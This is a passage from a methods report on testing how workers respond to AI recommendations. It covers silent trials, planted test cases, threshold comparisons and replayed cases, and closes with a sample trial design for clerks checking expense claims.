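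Planting test cases among real ones that come with AI advice is defensible only if a wrong decision on a test cannot hurt anyone. Each test should copy a closed case, and the software should reveal it as a test as soon as the worker decides, before any payment, letter or treatment follows. Managers should tell staff in advance that tests will appear, though not when. Even with these precautions, a fictional patient in an emergency department's queue would take time from real patients, so the method suits less urgent work better.

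The errors should also be ones the AI has actually made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Some test cases should contain correct recommendations, or a worker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The airport data have this weakness because they do not include false alarms. Tests should be infrequent, because people are more likely to notice a target when such targets are common.

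### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the AI processes current cases but staff cannot see its output. This shows how often the AI is wrong locally, which researchers need to know before they can say how much staff should trust it. The trial also supplies real errors for later tests.

A model's local accuracy can be very different from what its developers measured. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. These patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and their images were in a different format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Clinicians who based their trust in the first version on its development results would have relied on it far too much.

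Silent trials are also relatively easy to approve. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hospital governance teams could treat a British evaluation of AI for chest X-rays as a service evaluation because the AI's output did not affect care. Some outcomes can be checked without expert review. A London children's hospital stored predictions of how long 1,052 patients would stay, then compared them with the actual stays, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

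Silent trials vary in practice, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running them in healthcare. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the AI, but its records of their unaided decisions provide a baseline for a later trial that measures their response.

### Planning for faults, outages and thresholds

Researchers could learn from Allegheny County's faulty risk scores because they could compare them with corrected ones. An organisation can prepare for the next fault by saving what each worker saw, the model's inputs and the software version. Without these records, it may know that a fault occurred but not which decisions it affected.

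Outages can show how people work without the AI, but unplanned ones may happen when the system is busiest and the cases are unusual. Scheduling maintenance at random times avoids this problem. If the software keeps recording the recommendations it would have shown, researchers can compare decisions made with and without the advice on equally difficult cases. Wang and Baiocchi suggest this kind of recording for cases where advice is hidden.

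When an AI system flags findings above a confidence threshold, researchers can use routine cases to compare findings just above and just below it. In the veterinary experiment, a red triangle appeared beside any finding to which the AI gave a confidence of at least 60%. Findings at 59% and 61% should be almost equally likely to be present, so a jump at 60% in how often radiologists reported them would probably be due to the triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the AI's answers immediately and 11 points when they had recorded their own first.

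Such a jump shows that the triangle influenced people, but showing whether it helped requires ground truth for cases on both sides of the threshold. The comparison also provides little information about errors the AI makes with high confidence, which may be the hardest to catch. An organisation planning to use this method should fix the threshold in advance and save the exact scores, so that nobody can move a case from one side to the other.

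### Replaying past cases

Researchers can also give professionals real cases to which the researchers already know the answers. Mistakes then harm nobody, and several people can judge the same case. But two studies of fraud analysts at an online retailer suggest that small departures from ordinary work can change the result.

The retailer's software automatically approves low-risk transactions and rejects high-risk ones, leaving analysts to decide the uncertain cases. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested whether explanations of the risk score helped three analysts. It measured their accuracy on transactions selected so that half were fraudulent. The analysts were less accurate with the score than with the transaction data alone, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

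Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the true fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass suspicious transactions to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also added random and irrelevant explanations to test whether the explanations' content mattered.

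The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through mistakes. Approving a fraudulent $100 transaction counted as a $300 loss, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss, because some customers pay another way but others do not return. Each display covered 500 transactions.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
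|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| Data, score and one of three real explanations | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 seconds | 80.9–83.2% |
| Data, score and random or irrelevant explanation | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 seconds | 81.2–82.7% |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed analysts down and left them feeling more confident, but did not significantly improve their decisions. The score did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because analysts still missed about half of the fraud, even though they blocked fewer legitimate purchases.

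Amarasinghe and colleagues think the artificial fraud rate may have conflicted with what the analysts expected from experience. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the comparison does not show which one mattered. Explanations always came after the other displays, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession. An audit can oversample errors without changing the error rate workers see, because auditors choose cases after the workers have decided.

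A replay with too many AI errors could also make professionals look more careful than they are at work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters review 44 résumés each with AI of varying quality. Those with lower-quality AI were less likely to choose its recommended candidate automatically, according to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

Replays can also collect people's unaided answers without asking for them just before the advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists and 324 past patients. Some radiologists read the same chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, at least two weeks apart. A prediction changed their answers only in the session where they saw it, which suggests they had forgotten it by the next one. The ground truth was the average judgement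 of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist suspects disease because of a faint shadow, and the AI gives a high score because of the same shadow, the score adds little new evidence. A radiologist who treats it as a separate finding will become too confident.

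No patient's treatment depended on these answers. Still, the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so the artificial setting does not seem to have made them careless.

### A feasible study

These methods work best together because each supplies something the others lack. Suppose a large employer has 200 clerks who check travel expense claims. An AI system will recommend paying or querying each claim, and the employer wants to know whether a warning on doubtful recommendations would help clerks catch the system's errors. Mistakes in this work cost little and can be reversed, so it is a good place to start.

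| Weeks | What clerks see | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Nothing from the AI, which runs silently | The AI's error rate and clerks' unaided accuracy |
| 9–12 | Recommendations without warnings | How each clerk uses the AI before the trial |
| 13–24 | Recommendations, with warnings for a random half of clerks | The effect of the warnings |

During the silent weeks, auditors judge 2,400 randomly chosen claims. If the AI is wrong in 5% of them, the auditors will find about 120 errors and know the error rate to within about one percentage point. Copies of these claims become test items. Twenty clerks from outside the trial first replay some of the items to check that they look real and that the warning is clear.

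The researchers can randomize individual clerks instead of whole offices because the clerks work alone. Over the last 12 weeks, each clerk handles about 1,200 real claims and 12 test claims, six with wrong recommendations and six with right ones. A warning appears on a test claim only if the software would have put one on the original claim.

The main measure is the share of wrong recommendations that clerks accept on test claims. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share they catch takes 385 wrong recommendations per group, as calculated earlier. Each clerk sees six, and correcting for a correlation of 0.05 between the same clerk's responses raises the requirement to 481. A hundred clerks in each group provide 600, so the trial could lose nearly a fifth of its clerks and still have enough.

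Test claims cannot show whether the warning is worthwhile. If clerks catch ten percentage points more of the AI's errors, they correct an extra 0.5 claims in every 100. Rejecting just over half a percentage point more of the AI's correct recommendations would cancel that gain, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Twelve test claims per clerk are too few to detect such a small change.

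Auditors therefore also review real claims. They sample overridden claims, accepted claims with doubtful recommendations, and other accepted claims, then weight the results. The employer's logs already record every override, so the audit only has to estimate what share were mistakes. Clerks vary in how often they override, but researchers can reduce this noise by comparing each clerk with their own record from weeks 9 to 12.

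Two additions take little extra work. In a random 5% of real claims, clerks record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which shows whether they accepted an error because of the AI or would have made it anyway. The software also saves its doubt score for every claim in both groups, so researchers can compare claims just above and just below the warning threshold.

The researchers set the stopping rules before the trial begins:

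- The employer does not switch on the AI if its silent error rate is above 8%.
- Clerks return to checking claims without the AI if audits show that their final decisions have become clearly less accurate than in the silent weeks.
- Test claims stop immediately if one leads to a real payment or letter.
- If the developer updates the model, the trial pauses while the new version runs silently.
- Researchers compare the groups once at the halfway point, and end the trial early for success only if the p-value is below 0.005. Checking every week against the usual 0.05 would make a false success much more likely.

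The ICO similarly advises organisations to document their sampling method and acceptable error rates, and suggests having a manual process ready in case the system fails.

Clerks know from the start that test claims will appear and that managers will see only group results. Six wrong recommendations are far too few to judge an individual clerk. If these tests worked like the airport's, a clerk's score would have a reliability of about 0.12.
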